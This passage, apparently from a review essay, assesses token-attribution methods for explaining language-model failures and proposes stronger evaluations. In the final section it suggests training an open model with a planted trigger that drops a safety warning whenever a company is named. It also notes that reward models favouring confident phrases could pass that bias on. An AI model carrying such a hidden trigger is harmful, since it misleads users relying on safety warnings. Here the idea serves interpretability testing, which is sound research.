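The researchers could analyse only about 196 of 926 failures, or 21%. They kept a failure only if replacing a single token corrected the reply and the model had clearly preferred the wrong token. An error that builds up over several steps would not qualify. The method should therefore work best on the cases they kept.

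The scores also didn't find these faults, because the tests had already marked the replies as wrong. The researchers knew the right token before they looked at the highlights, then judged by eye whether the highlights explained the error. When a model used a comma, anyone could guess without the scores that it had paid too little attention to the word "commas" in the prompt. The study didn't compare the highlights with shuffled scores or with the guesses of people who saw only the prompt and the mistake.

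There is some evidence beyond the researchers' judgement. Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens, on average, was enough to stop the model from producing the wrong token. This suggests that the scores identified words that influenced the model's output, although avoiding one wrong token doesn't guarantee a correct reply. Tan and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which part of a prompt to rewrite, but they don't test whether the rewritten prompts work better on new tasks.

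Recent work on retrieval systems, which look up documents before answering, has mostly used evidence other than word-importance scores. Guo, Lin and colleagues traced how information from the documents moved through a model's layers in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026). They used the patterns to detect wrong answers, then altered the model's internal signals to keep the answer tied to the question. This supports looking inside the model, but it doesn't show that scores for the input words would have been enough.

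Some systems run several searches, basing each new query on the last result, so an early mistake can change every later query. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) argues that a developer can't tell which search caused a wrong answer just by inspecting the record. It proposes planting a fault at a known step, letting the system continue, and checking whether a diagnostic method finds that step. If the system still answers correctly, the planted fault did not cause a failure, even if it looks suspicious.

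Reward models, which grade replies during the training of other models, would be an obvious place to look for shortcuts, because one that gives extra points for confident phrases would teach other models to use them. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compute token scores for a reward model. Each score is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the token's embedding and that of a meaningless token, which is integrated gradients with a single point. They use the scores as training rewards, not to look for faults. On one mathematics test, they report an 11.5% improvement over rewarding only the final outcome. If the reward model favoured certain phrases, faithful token scores would pass that bias on to the model being trained.

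### Long prompts and closed models

The prompts for AI assistants in Tan and colleagues' study averaged 12,374 tokens. Removing each token in turn would take that many runs of the model, while AttnLRP needs one backward pass through the network. Removing whole sentences instead takes fewer runs, but it can hide a fault caused by one word.

A developer who can use a model only through its public interface may see the text of its replies but not the probabilities that ContextCite needs. The developer could estimate them by generating many replies for each shortened context and counting how often the statement appears. Estimating a probability to within 10 percentage points takes up to about 96 replies, so 32 contexts would need up to about 3,000. Recognising the same statement in different words adds another source of error.

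In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network on a closed model's prompts and replies. The network learns to tell real prompt-reply pairs from mismatched ones, and a second network uses it to pick the prompt sentences that best match a sentence in the reply. After training, the method needs no further calls to the closed model. The researchers describe the results as observational, not causal. This seriously limits the method for debugging, because a sentence can match the reply in meaning without having influenced it, and the sentence that caused a strange reply may not match it at all.

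Even with full access, removing text can be uninformative if the model learned the answer in training. A model that names Paris as the capital of France when given an article about the city will probably do the same without the article. Partly for this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that removal tests are unsuitable for large language models, which seems too strong. If the reply doesn't change, a score near zero is correct in the sense that the model didn't need the article. But the score can't show whether the model used the article when it was there.

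### Evidence that would show the scores still help

The trial with planted faults should be adapted for models that generate text. For example, researchers could train a current open model to leave out a safety warning whenever a document mentions a certain company. The prompts should be thousands of words long. In some of them, the company's name should affect the answer only through the model's written reasoning, to test whether a method can trace a fault back through that reasoning.

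The scores should also have to beat a simple search. If one sentence out of 98 is responsible for a reply, a tester can find it in seven runs by repeatedly deleting half of the remaining sentences, while ContextCite needs 32. The search can fail if either of two sentences is enough to produce the reply, so the trial should include such cases. Every method should get the same number of runs.

A second test could use real failures. One group of developers would see a prompt, the faulty reply and the scores, and another group would see the same prompt and reply without the scores. Both groups would rewrite the prompt to prevent the fault, and the researchers would try the new prompts on tasks that neither group had seen. If the group with scores wrote better prompts in the same time, that would be much stronger evidence that the scores help than highlights that seem to explain a mistake after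 someone has pointed it out.
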